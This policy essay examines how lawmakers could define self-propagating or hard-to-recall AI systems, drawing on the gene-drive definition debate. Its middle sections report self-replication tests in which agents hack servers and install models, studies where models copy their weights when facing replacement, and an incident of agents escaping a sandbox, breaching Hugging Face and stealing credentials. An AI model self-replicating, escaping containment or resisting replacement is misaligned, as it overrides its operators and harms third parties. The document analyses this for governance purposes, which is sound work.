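# Defining the covered technology when restricting self-propagating or hard-to-recall AI systems

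## What has to be defined, and why gene drives are a useful comparison

A self-propagating AI system is one that can get working copies of itself running on computers its operator does not control, without a person making each copy. Evaluators already test AI models for parts of this ability. A hard-to-recall AI system is one that nobody can reliably withdraw after release, whether or not it spreads by itself. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is hard to recall because its developer cannot reach the copies on other people's computers.

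Legislators or treaty negotiators who want to restrict self-propagating or hard-to-recall AI systems must first define the restricted class, the set of systems they mean to cover. Its boundary is hard to draw. Backup programs, software updaters and cloud management tools routinely copy software between machines, and nobody wants to ban them. But a model that spreads only because people share it may be just as impossible to recall as one that copies itself.

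The debate over how to define gene drives is a precedent for AI. A gene drive is a genetic element that an animal passes to more than the usual half of its offspring, so releasing a small number of carriers can change a whole wild population. Since 2016, governments and scientists have argued, mostly under a United Nations biodiversity treaty, about which organisms and techniques a restriction on gene drives should cover. They even disagree about whether the term includes natural cases.

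### The scope clause and the definition

A restriction usually sets out what it covers in a scope clause ("this regulation applies to X") and a definition ("X means ..."). Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, separates scope from definition and divides scope into four parts: what the rule regulates (material scope), whom it regulates (personal scope), where it applies (territorial scope) and when (temporal scope). His revised text quotes the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which applied to, among others, providers placing AI systems on the market in the Union, wherever those providers were based. Here "AI systems" is the material scope, "providers" the personal scope and "in the Union" the territorial scope. The definition determined what counted as an AI system.

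A ban on building self-propagating AI systems and a ban on releasing them could share one definition and still cover very different conduct. A drafter can also define the technology broadly and narrow the rule's scope elsewhere. Schuett thinks the Commission did this. He calls the draft's definition of AI an "empty shell" because the real limits were in two annexes, one listing technical approaches and the other listing high-risk uses.

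A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett traces the duty to avoid over-inclusion to the principle of proportionality, under which European Union law may not go further than its objectives require, and the duty to avoid under-inclusion to the requirement that a rule be effective. Both tests depend on the rule's purpose, so nobody can judge a definition without knowing what harm the drafter wanted to prevent.

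A definition that is too broad is often also too narrow. Schuett points out that a statute defining AI as software that achieves goals in the world would cover a harmless game-playing program but miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal. Similarly, a clause on "any software able to copy itself to another computer" would cover backup programs but miss open-weight models.

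Schuett adds that a definition should be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, easy to apply with the information normally available, and flexible enough to survive technical change. These requirements can conflict. For example, a list of named techniques is precise today but may be out of date in three years. Schuett argues that precision still matters even though courts have always dealt with imprecise words, because some definitions are vaguer than others, and leaving the matter to judges passes the problem to them without reducing it.

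Definitions of a technology differ in what they look at, and three kinds matter most here.

A capability-based definition covers things based on what they can do. For example, a rule for every electric bicycle whose motor can push it past 25 kilometres an hour applies even if the owner never rides above ten.

A process-based definition classifies a technology by how someone made, trained or released it. For example, whether an egg is "free-range" depends on how the farmer kept the hens, and no test of the egg would show it.

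An effect-based definition covers things based on what they cause or are likely to cause. A bylaw against noise that keeps neighbours awake, for example, applies to a trumpet, a dog or a heat pump only when it makes that much noise.

Schuett uses a similar sorting, by how a system is made, what it can do and what people use it for, but a use is not the same as an effect. By his scoring, no category alone avoids both over- and under-inclusion. Capabilities fail, for instance, because an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects but pose very different risks. He therefore prefers to combine elements, as in a rule for law-enforcement facial recognition (a use) that relies on supervised learning (a technique).

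### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs and pass one of each pair to each offspring. The glossary of the US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) defines an allele as a variant form of a gene at a particular place on a chromosome. If a mosquito carries a new allele on only one chromosome of a pair, about half of its offspring receive it. An allele that neither helps nor harms its carriers therefore has no tendency to become more common. In a large population, such an allele stays near 1% if it starts at a frequency of 1%.

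A gene drive breaks this rule by copying itself. *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive* (Courtier-Orgogozo, 2025) describes the design that has received the most attention. Engineers insert DNA with genes for two parts of CRISPR, a gene-editing system taken from bacteria. One part is a cutting protein, Cas9, and the other is a guide molecule that leads Cas9 to the matching spot on the partner chromosome. Cas9 cuts the partner chromosome there, and the cell repairs the break by using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the whole insert into the gap. Both chromosomes now carry the drive. When this happens in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, nearly every offspring inherits the drive, and the process repeats in the next generation.

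If *q* is the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of that gene in the population, and animals mate at random, a fertilised egg receives two drive copies with probability *q*², and one drive copy and one ordinary copy with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Under normal inheritance, animals with one of each pass on the drive half the time, so its frequency in the next generation is *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*), which equals *q*. With perfect conversion, they pass it on every time, so the next generation's frequency is *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*), or 2*q* − *q*².

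While the drive is rare the *q*² term hardly matters, and the frequency roughly doubles each generation. Starting from 1%, and assuming that the drive costs its carriers nothing:

| Generation | Gene drive | Ordinary neutral allele |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | about 1% |
| 4 | 15% | about 1% |
| 6 | 47% | about 1% |
| 7 | 72% | about 1% |
| 8 | 92% | about 1% |

The share of ordinary copies, 1 − *q*, is squared each generation, so a starting share of 0.99 falls to 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%, after seven generations.

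Real drives fall short of this ideal, though not by much in caged mosquitoes. *Experimental population modification of the malaria vector mosquito, Anopheles stephensi* reports data consistent with copying rates of 95% in females and 98% in males. Carrying the drive also lowers an animal's fitness. If carriers have a fitness of 1 − *s* compared with ordinary animals, as in the model of *Spatial gene drives and pushed genetic waves* (2017), a rare drive with perfect conversion multiplies by about 2(1 − *s*) per generation. With *s* at 0.3, the drive still grows by 40% a generation, while natural selection would steadily remove an ordinary allele with the same fitness reduction. A drive can thus spread while harming its carriers, and some engineers want this. Courtier-Orgogozo cites a drive that sterilizes females with two copies and that eliminated caged mosquito populations in 8 to 12 generations.

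Resistance is a more serious obstacle. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut without using the template, and the altered site no longer matches the guide. Animals with the altered site are immune to the drive, and their descendants may become common. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, modelled this for drives meant to alter a population rather than suppress it. In their model, resistance kept the drive from reaching every animal in a large population, but even the least effective drives reported by then were likely to invade widely. All of this evidence comes from models and cage experiments, and as of 2025 nobody had released a gene drive into the wild.

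### The treaty behind the precedent

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) is a United Nations treaty on the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity. Nearly every state has joined it, but the United States has not ratified it. The treaty's articles bind its parties, and Article 8(g) requires them to regulate living modified organisms likely to harm biodiversity. The Cartagena Protocol, an agreement under the Convention, sets rules for the safe handling, transport and use of these organisms. It has been in force since September 2003 and binds the states that have joined it. The Protocol covers organisms with engineered gene drives.

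The parties also meet regularly as the Conference of the Parties (COP) and adopt decisions, which have much less legal force than the treaty. A COP decision generally creates no new obligation by itself, but it records what governments could agree on, influences how they read the treaty, and directs the work of its expert bodies. Jesse Reynolds, in Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives*, describes the 2018 decision on gene drives as urging caution and calling on states to assess and manage risks, without citing any article of the Convention. The parties had rejected wording closer to a moratorium. The difference in legal force matters when borrowing language from the CBD, because wording that negotiators accept in a nonbinding decision may be far too loose for a statute with penalties.

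### How far the comparison goes

Writers on AI have rarely looked to gene drives. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) briefly mentions them in a list of valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects historical cases of technological restraint as lessons for AI, from weather weapons to a Soviet internet, but does not include gene drives. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which tabulates more than fifty ways of framing AI, does not include them either. None of these works uses gene drives to decide how a legal definition should be written, so the comparison is best treated as an untested analogy.

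The nuclear analogy is far more common than the gene drive one. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) replies that writers use the analogy for several purposes that do not depend on similarity, such as making ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. That defence gives little help to drafters, who can copy a definition or learn from its failure only if the two technologies are alike in the features the definition relies on. The wrong analogy can also mislead a court. The Institute for Law & AI notes that lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, with very different results under the laws of war.

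Gene drives resemble these AI systems in three ways. The first is that a single actor's release can affect everybody. In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) argue that making a standard self-propagating drive is probably equivalent to creating a new and highly invasive species, since a handful of animals may be enough to carry it into a new population. Kevin Esvelt was among the scientists who first described CRISPR drives of this type, in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, and had suggested using them for conservation. He now called that suggestion a mistake. They also expect people to help drives spread, as happened when someone smuggled a rabbit-killing virus into New Zealand. AI models need even less help to spread. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials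 and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out.

It is also doubtful that a released gene drive or open-weight AI model can be withdrawn. A farmer can stop spraying an insecticide, but a gene drive continues after people stop releasing the mosquitoes that carry it, and the proposed remedies all involve releasing more modified insects. In one experiment that Courtier-Orgogozo reviews, researchers added males carrying an antidote gene to large mosquito cages every three or four days for weeks. This halted the drive's spread, but the drive was still present after more than 200 days. Similarly, taking down an open-weight model does not remove the copies already downloaded.

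The boundary of the class is also contested for both gene drives and AI systems, partly because not everything that spreads does so without limit. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation* (Naegeli, Bresson and colleagues, 2020), written for the European Food Safety Authority, separates drives that could persist indefinitely from self-limiting ones. One self-limiting design is the "daisy drive", a chain of elements in which each drives the next. Nothing drives the first element, so it gradually disappears from the population. The second then has nothing to copy it and also disappears, and so on until the whole drive stops. Deciding whether a restriction should cover daisy drives is much like deciding whether to cover an AI agent that can copy itself only inside its owner's data centre.

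Gene drives are a poor comparison for how self-propagating AI systems spread. A gene drive needs sexual reproduction, so it moves no faster than the generations of its host and stays within one species, apart from rare crosses and stray transfers of DNA. A regulator can name the species and look up where it lives. An AI copy has no species or generation time, and it can cross a border in the time a file transfer takes. But it needs a computer to run on, and a large model needs a powerful and expensive one. Because computers have owners, a law can require a cloud company to look for unauthorised copies and shut them down, and can punish it for failing to. Wild mosquitoes have no owner on whom to place such a duty. An AI rule can therefore place duties on the owners of computers as well as on developers, a possibility that the gene drive debate gives little guidance on.

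Gene drives also differ from AI systems in what their developers intend. People who build a self-sustaining gene drive want it to spread, and Naegeli and colleagues remark that confining one in a field trial would defeat the point of releasing it. A definition of gene drives can therefore rely on the designer's intention and still cover most of what matters. Most AI developers are trying to build something useful, and their systems may become able to spread as a by-product of skill at programming and running computer systems. A definition based on the designer's intention would miss those systems.

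## Which property to restrict: copying, spreading or resisting recall

If the developer's intention cannot define the restricted class for AI, some property of the systems has to. Two properties usually come up together, that the system spreads by itself and that nobody can take it back, but a system can have either one without the other. A computer worm can spread by itself and then delete itself after a week. A leaked photograph does not copy itself, yet its owner will never get it back. A drafter should therefore name each property they are worried about and restrict only those.

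A system can also make copies without spreading. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that it trains its most capable models to start a small number of sub-agents and divide a job among them. (An agent is a model connected to software tools that let it act on a computer as well as answer questions.) Copies like these normally stay where the operator put them and stop when the job is done. Spreading begins when copies reach computers the operator does not control, and continues only if those copies can make more.

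### Four cases that a definition must separate

A self-copying model puts its own weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, on another machine and starts them running there.

An agent or prompt can spread while the model stays where it is. A prompt is text that instructs a model, and some prompts can make a model pass them on. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, mention a 2024 experiment in which Cohen and colleagues made a malicious prompt spread from one AI-powered application to another without moving any model.

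A shared open-weight model spreads because people download it and pass it on. It may have no ability to copy anything.

A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer owns or rents. Users send it requests over the internet and never hold the weights.

| Case | What multiplies | Who or what makes the copies | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying model | Weights and the software that runs them | The model | Not once copies run on other people's computers |
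| Travelling agent or prompt | Instructions, sometimes small programs | AI systems that read or run them | Only in part: cutting off the model leaves the text in circulation |
| Shared open-weight model | Weights | People | No |
| Hosted model | Nothing outside the developer's computers | Nobody | Yes, as long as the weights stay secret |

A restriction on systems that copy themselves misses an open-weight model that people share. A restriction on systems that nobody can recall covers that model but misses a hosted model that can copy itself but has not yet done so. Both restrictions may miss a prompt that spreads from system to system, because the prompt is not an AI system and the model it runs on has not moved.

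A system can also change from one case to another. If a thief publishes the weights of a hosted model, it becomes a shared open-weight model, even though its weights have not changed. Whether anyone can recall a model depends on who holds copies of it, so testing the model alone cannot settle the question.

Self-improvement is a separate property from spreading. An AI system can help to design its successor inside one locked data centre, and a model that never changes can still spread. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, uses one group of tests for AI that speeds up AI research and another for AI that replicates across computers. A clause on "self-replicating or self-improving systems" would bring a good deal of ordinary AI research under a rule about spreading. If a legislature wants to restrict self-improvement, it should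 do so in a separate clause with its own definition.

### What tests of self-copying have found

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that open-weight models could copy themselves. In a later Fudan study, which Air and colleagues summarise, Pan and colleagues found that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts. The main criticism is that the researchers had given the model direct access to the target, so it had to move files and start a program but did not have to break in. The result shows that a fairly small model can carry out the copying step, but not that it could spread.

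The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out, setting them up on new computers, and staying on those computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. Nobody ran the tasks as one continuous job, which would be much harder to complete. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

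The UK AI Security Institute later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

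Five months later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a server and then install a working AI model and its supporting software there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
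| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% |

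The researchers also tested whether copies could make copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented computer in Canada, and it spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. They stopped it after the third copy. In a larger set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, copies were less successful than the original, with the success rate falling from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

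The servers were easy targets because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers had made sure the agent could reach the next one. The agents had also been told to copy themselves. Evidence that models try to do this without an instruction is thinner. Air and colleagues cite one study in which over half of the models tested attempted it under operational pressure, and another in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Both studies put the models in contrived situations, and the UK AI Security Institute had found no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025.

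Counting refusals makes the success rate much lower. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all attempts. Leaving refusals out is still reasonable for an open-weight model, because people who download it can quickly and cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse. The developer of a hosted model can keep that training in place, so the rate that includes refusals may be closer to what a user could get the model to do.

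For a drafter, whose weights the model copied matters as much as how often it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the highest score, but it could not reach its own weights, which Anthropic holds, so the researchers had it install a Qwen model instead. A definition that requires "copies of itself" would not cover what this system did, even though it was the most capable in the experiment. In some successful runs, the agent also downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying the researchers' files. The result was still a working model on a computer that the agent had broken into, but a lawyer could argue that the agent had copied nothing from its own machine.

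The word "self-replicating" can also describe something a model writes, even when the model's own weights are not copied. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to write a "genome" that could replicate and whose offspring could replicate in turn. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, but none of the eighteen smaller models did. A court applying a clause on "self-replicating AI" would have to guess whether the legislature meant to include this kind of replication.

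AI companies now give self-copying less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic initially made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint, and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. A legislature that restricts self-copying would therefore be regulating a capability on which these companies have loosened their own rules.

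### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on very hard cybersecurity problems, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the problems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and a version of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both were running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do.

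The agents copied a lot of material but apparently did not copy themselves. OpenAI lists the copied material as passwords and access keys, some internal data, parts of private datasets and four private code repositories. The agents reposted some of it in public places. OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July that the agents also used four accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI does not report any copying of the models' weights, but it does not expressly rule it out.

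On this account, the incident was closer to the travelling agent than to self-propagation in the sense of a model setting up working copies of itself elsewhere. The agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that carried out their commands, while the models seem to have stayed on OpenAI's machines. Instructions also spread from agent to agent. The agents had turned a piece of shared software into a message board, and OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another posted "GO". A clause about models copying their weights would not have covered this incident.

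Recall worked, but it came late and did not bring back the data. One OpenAI team noticed an agent going online without permission in late May. In this episode, the agents first reached the internet on July 8, but OpenAI did not connect its own models with the break-in until July 20. It had shut down the research model and locked away its weights by July 23, and it found and shut down one more version on July 29.

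### Withdrawing a hosted model and an open-weight one

A month earlier, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its hosted Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. The order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it applied export controls to model access as well as to the models themselves. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks.

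The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Its other models stayed available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes. The department then relaxed the controls, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Anthropic withdrew and restored one of the most capable AI models in the world within 19 days, without having to visit or search any customer's computer.

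If the government had sent the same letter to the developer of Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, the developer could have taken the file off its own pages. But everyone who already had the file could have kept running the model on a single data-centre chip of a kind many companies rent out. That makes releasing weights an obvious trigger for a legal rule.

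Recall has limits even for a hosted model. Anthropic could stop people from using Fable 5 but could not withdraw the programs they had already written with it. Recall also depends on the developer keeping control of the model and being willing to use that control. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced after the July incident, would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

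### Self-sustaining and self-limiting gene drives

Biologists face the same choice of whether to restrict everything that copies itself or only what they cannot stop. A self-sustaining gene drive keeps copying itself as long as there are ordinary chromosomes to convert, while a self-limiting one, such as the daisy drive, is designed to copy itself for a time and then die out.

In a split gene drive, engineers put the gene for the cutting protein and the gene for the guide molecule in different places in the genome. The guide gene copies itself only in animals that also carry the cutting protein. Animals inherit the protein's gene in the ordinary way, and the copying stops as that gene becomes rarer. A prompt that travels between AI systems is similarly dependent, since it spreads only when a model reads it. Whoever controls the models can therefore stop the prompt without finding every copy.

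Threshold designs show that even a self-sustaining technology may be recallable. Suppose that animals with one copy of an engineered element are half as fit as animals with two copies or none, and that they mate at random. If the element makes up 60% of the gene copies in a population, its share rises to about 63% in the next generation. If it starts at 40%, it falls to about 37%. The threshold is one half, and the element eventually takes over if it starts above that share and disappears if it starts below. People can therefore reverse a release by adding enough ordinary animals to push the element below the threshold, although they may need a great many.

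An organism can also be impossible to recall without a gene drive. Australians released cane toads, which have no gene drive, in 1935 to control beetles, and nobody has been able to remove them. A restriction on "organisms that cannot be recalled" would therefore cover far more than gene drives. Similarly, a restriction on AI systems that cannot be recalled would cover every open-weight model, including small ones that can do no harm worth regulating.

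Esvelt and Gemmell worried mainly about self-sustaining drives and pointed to newer designs that would stay local. A drafter who agrees with them would restrict copying without a built-in limit and leave daisy drives and split drives to ordinary regulation. That approach depends on the limit holding. A mutation or a chance rearrangement of DNA might remove it, and a user might delete the line of code that stops an AI agent after three copies.

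The two groups differ in how many further copies each copy produces, on average, before it stops working. Anything that copies itself keeps growing only if that number is above one. For a rare gene drive with perfect conversion, it is about 2(1 − *s*), where *s* is the fitness cost. For an AI system, it is the number of attempts each copy can make multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. At the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved against easy targets, a copy would need more than three attempts before someone shut it down. At 6%, it would need about 17. Whether an AI system keeps spreading therefore depends on how well other people defend their computers and how fast they react, as well as on the model.

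### Questions to answer before writing the definition

1. *Which harm is the restriction meant to prevent?* If the harm is that copies appear on computers whose owners never agreed to them, the property to restrict is self-propagation. If it is that a mistake becomes permanent, the property is resistance to recall.

2. *If both matter, does the law say "and" or "or"?* A restriction on systems that copy themselves *and* resist recall covers Qwen3.6-27B but leaves out a hosted model with the same skill. With *or*, it covers both of them, along with every harmless open-weight model.

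3. *What has to be copied?* The answer could be the system's own weights, any model's weights, or an agent's instructions. Only the second would cover what Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests, and none of the three clearly covers the July incident, in which the agents ran a small program of their own on someone else's servers.

4. *Is one copy enough?* A system that can install itself once is far more common than one whose copies can do it again. A drafter who is afraid of runaway spread may want to require the second, and will then have to say whether a built-in limit takes a system out of the class.

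5. *Whose computers count?* The definition needs to refer to control or consent, and to say whose, or it will cover ordinary backup and cloud software.

6. *Who must be unable to recall the system, and how quickly?* OpenAI could shut down its research model at any time, but 12 days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and its discovery of what they had done. If the law asks only whether recall is possible, that model passes. If it asks whether recall would come in time to prevent the harm, the model fails.

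7. *Does the restriction apply to what a system could do or to what it has done?* The first allows a regulator to act before any harm occurs but depends on tests like those above, whose results change with the difficulty of the target and the treatment of refusals. The second is easier to prove, but for a system that nobody can recall it comes too late.

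## Which word to use: the dispute over the term "gene drive"

Once drafters know which property they want to restrict, they have to name the restricted class. A statute can define a word to mean almost anything, but the name still matters because many people will hear it without reading the definition, and it can influence judges who do read the definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox. Read literally, the law's definition covered nearly any toxic chemical used to do harm. The US Supreme Court ruled for her anyway, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she had used a chemical weapon.

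Gene drive researchers and their critics argued over the term "gene drive" in four short articles between 2020 and 2023. None of the articles contained a draft law, but what a restriction covered would depend heavily on which of their definitions it used.

### Should the term include natural gene drives?

Alphey, Crisanti and colleagues (2020) wrote *Standardizing the definition of gene drive* to get scientists, officials and the public to use the same words, because eleven policy documents on gene drives had no common definition. The four authors wrote as members of the gene drive community and worked at the Pirbright Institute, Imperial College London, the University of Padova, the University of California San Diego and the firm Leverage Science. They approached more than 60 researchers and stakeholders and published definitions that the signatories agreed on.

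Alphey and colleagues noted that people use "gene drive" for a process (biased inheritance), an object (the DNA that causes it) and a tool (a way to change a population). Their definition of the object covers "any genetic element able to bias its inheritance within a population". This includes natural elements such as transposons, which are pieces of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in a genome. They call a drive "engineered" or "synthetic" if someone made it with recombinant DNA techniques.

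The argument for this broad meaning is that it fits the biology, since many kinds of gene drive exist in nature and engineers often imitate them. It is broader than the usual description of a gene drive as DNA that more than half of the offspring inherit, because it also covers elements that spread by making animals with rival versions less fit, as some threshold designs do. Nor does an element have to spread in all circumstances to count as a gene drive.

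This breadth would cause trouble in a restriction. Natural gene drives and the remnants of old ones are widespread, so a ban on releasing "any organism that contains a gene drive" could apply to a conservation agency that moves wild mice from one reserve to another. A ban's scope would also depend on which of the three senses it used. A ban on gene drives as objects could stop a laboratory from keeping a modified mosquito in a cage, while a ban on gene drives as tools might apply only when someone tried to change a population.

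In *Natural selfish genetic elements should not be defined as gene drives*, Wells and Steinbrecher (2022) objected from outside the gene drive research community. Both worked at EcoNexus, a research organisation in Oxford. They argued that sharing a name with natural elements makes engineered systems sound familiar and safe, which discourages scrutiny. Their example was a report from the International Union for Conservation of Nature that introduced gene drive as "a ubiquitous natural phenomenon". They added that the term referred to technology when it appeared in the 2000s, and that researchers had since widened it without explaining why.

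Wells and Steinbrecher also saw real differences in risk. Engineers choose the DNA to suit human purposes and can design it to prevent resistance from emerging. Many designs would permanently add genes for a certain kind of DNA-cutting protein to the genomes of animals or plants, and the two knew of no case where this had happened naturally. They therefore wanted a narrower definition that required both intention and genetic engineering.

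A ban that used their definition would not apply to wild mice. But a regulator would have to prove two things, and a laboratory that made a gene drive by accident could reply that it never intended to.

James, O'Brochta and colleagues (2023), in *A gene drive is a gene drive*, defended the broad term. Two of the four had also written the 2020 article, and the other two worked at the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health in the United States. All four pointed out that people can also use natural drives deliberately. Scientists had earlier proposed releasing mosquitoes with natural genes that skew the sex ratio, so that too few females would remain to spread disease. More recently, engineers had used a natural driving element in mice, the *t* haplotype, to spread mutations that disable a female fertility gene.

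Wells and Steinbrecher's definition covers the mouse project, which involved both intention and genetic engineering. The mosquito proposal is a harder case because their definition would not cover it, even though it would have used a gene drive to change a wild population deliberately, without genetic engineering.

James and colleagues' most persuasive argument is about the use of evidence. Nobody has released an engineered gene drive, so there are no field data on one, but biologists have studied natural drives for about 50 years. If the two have different names, people who assess the risks of engineered drives may neglect that research. James and colleagues respond to the worry about false reassurance by saying that regulators have to assess biotechnology products case by case, and that many natural substances are well known to be poisonous.

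That reply assumes that the product is already regulated. If the scope clause leaves an organism out, no regulator has to assess it. Risk assessors can also learn from natural drives whether or not the law restricts them. The argument about evidence therefore supports a broad term more strongly in a guide to risk assessment than in a ban.

In *Engineered and natural gene drives*, Medina and Kuzma (2023) accepted that natural and engineered drives share the same mechanisms but denied that this makes them the same kind of thing. Raul Medina is an entomologist at Texas A&M University, and Jennifer Kuzma works at the Genetic Engineering and Society Center at North Carolina State University. They proposed the terms "natural gene drive" and "engineered gene drive". In their view, animals with natural drives have had a very long time to adapt to their surroundings, while the worst effects of engineered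 drives would still lie ahead. They would merge the categories only if data collected over time showed them to be equivalent.

Medina and Kuzma were also concerned about trust. Social scientists have found that people often reject genetically modified products as unnatural, so the public might see a single label as an attempt to hide the engineering. They thought that developers, who tend to be optimistic about their technology, should not settle the terms alone.

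The ecological argument works best for a natural drive that stays where it evolved. If people move it somewhere new, the species there will not have evolved alongside it. Some natural elements also entered their hosts recently. A transposon called the P element, for example, spread through wild fruit flies around the world during the twentieth century. The argument about trust relies on research into other products, and none of the four articles tested how people react to "gene drive" with and without an adjective.

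The three definitions would have these results in a ban on releases:

| What someone releases | Any element that biases its inheritance | Engineered, with intention | Engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild mice that happen to carry a natural drive | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mosquitoes bred with a natural drive to reduce disease | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An organism in which a laboratory made a drive by accident | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
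| Mosquitoes with a CRISPR drive built to spread | Covered | Covered | Covered |

"Engineered gene drive" is the best of the three for a restriction. It leaves out ordinary wildlife without requiring proof of anyone's intention, and a separate clause could cover natural drives that people move on purpose. It should also be the easiest to agree on. All four articles use "engineered" or "synthetic" to distinguish these drives from natural ones, and the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity use "engineered gene drives". The disagreement is mostly about what "gene drive" means on its own, so a drafter can avoid it by always adding the adjective.

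Scientists still use the noun both ways. *Conceptual risk assessment of mosquito population modification gene-drive systems to control malaria* (October 2023) defines gene drive as a "natural or synthetic phenomenon". *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* (January 2026) contrasts "synthetic gene drives" with "natural selfish elements".

### How a student competition enforced its definition

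The organisers of the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), which student teams enter each year with organisms they have engineered, had to write a definition and then apply it. *iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) describes how a University of Minnesota team tried to build a gene drive in yeast in 2016, together with a second drive to reverse its effects. The students got only some of the components to work. The organisers learned what the team was doing when the students arrived to present the project. The team had used no pathogens or invasive species, and the professional who reviewed its safety form had not noticed anything unusual.

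In February 2017 iGEM published a rule prohibiting gene drive projects that don't have special permission. According to its *Safety Policies* (2017), a gene drive "includes" Cas9 or another DNA-cutting protein integrated into the genome of a sexually reproducing organism "and/or the use of a drive to impact the progeny".

Millett and colleagues describe this as a definition by function. The organisers were worried about effects on whole ecosystems, whatever the technique, and expected a definition tied to one technique to go out of date quickly. Yet most of the wording names a technique, and only the last few words are about function. Those words are circular because they define a gene drive partly as the use of a drive.

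Three teams in 2017 and three in 2018 declared they were working on gene drives, and iGEM's safety committee decided all six were mistaken. Some had inserted the gene for a cutting protein at a random place in the genome. A drive of this type copies itself only if it sits where its protein cuts, so a randomly placed gene would be very unlikely to spread. Others were working with somatic cells, which do not pass their genes to offspring.

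The technical part of the wording is a likelier cause of the confusion than the limits of a function-based definition, which Millett and colleagues blame. A team that inserted Cas9 at random into the genome of a sexually reproducing organism had done what the 2017 text described, so its declaration was arguably correct. The text described an ingredient of a gene drive without requiring the arrangement that makes it spread. A clause on "any AI agent able to copy files and start programs on another computer" would have the same fault.

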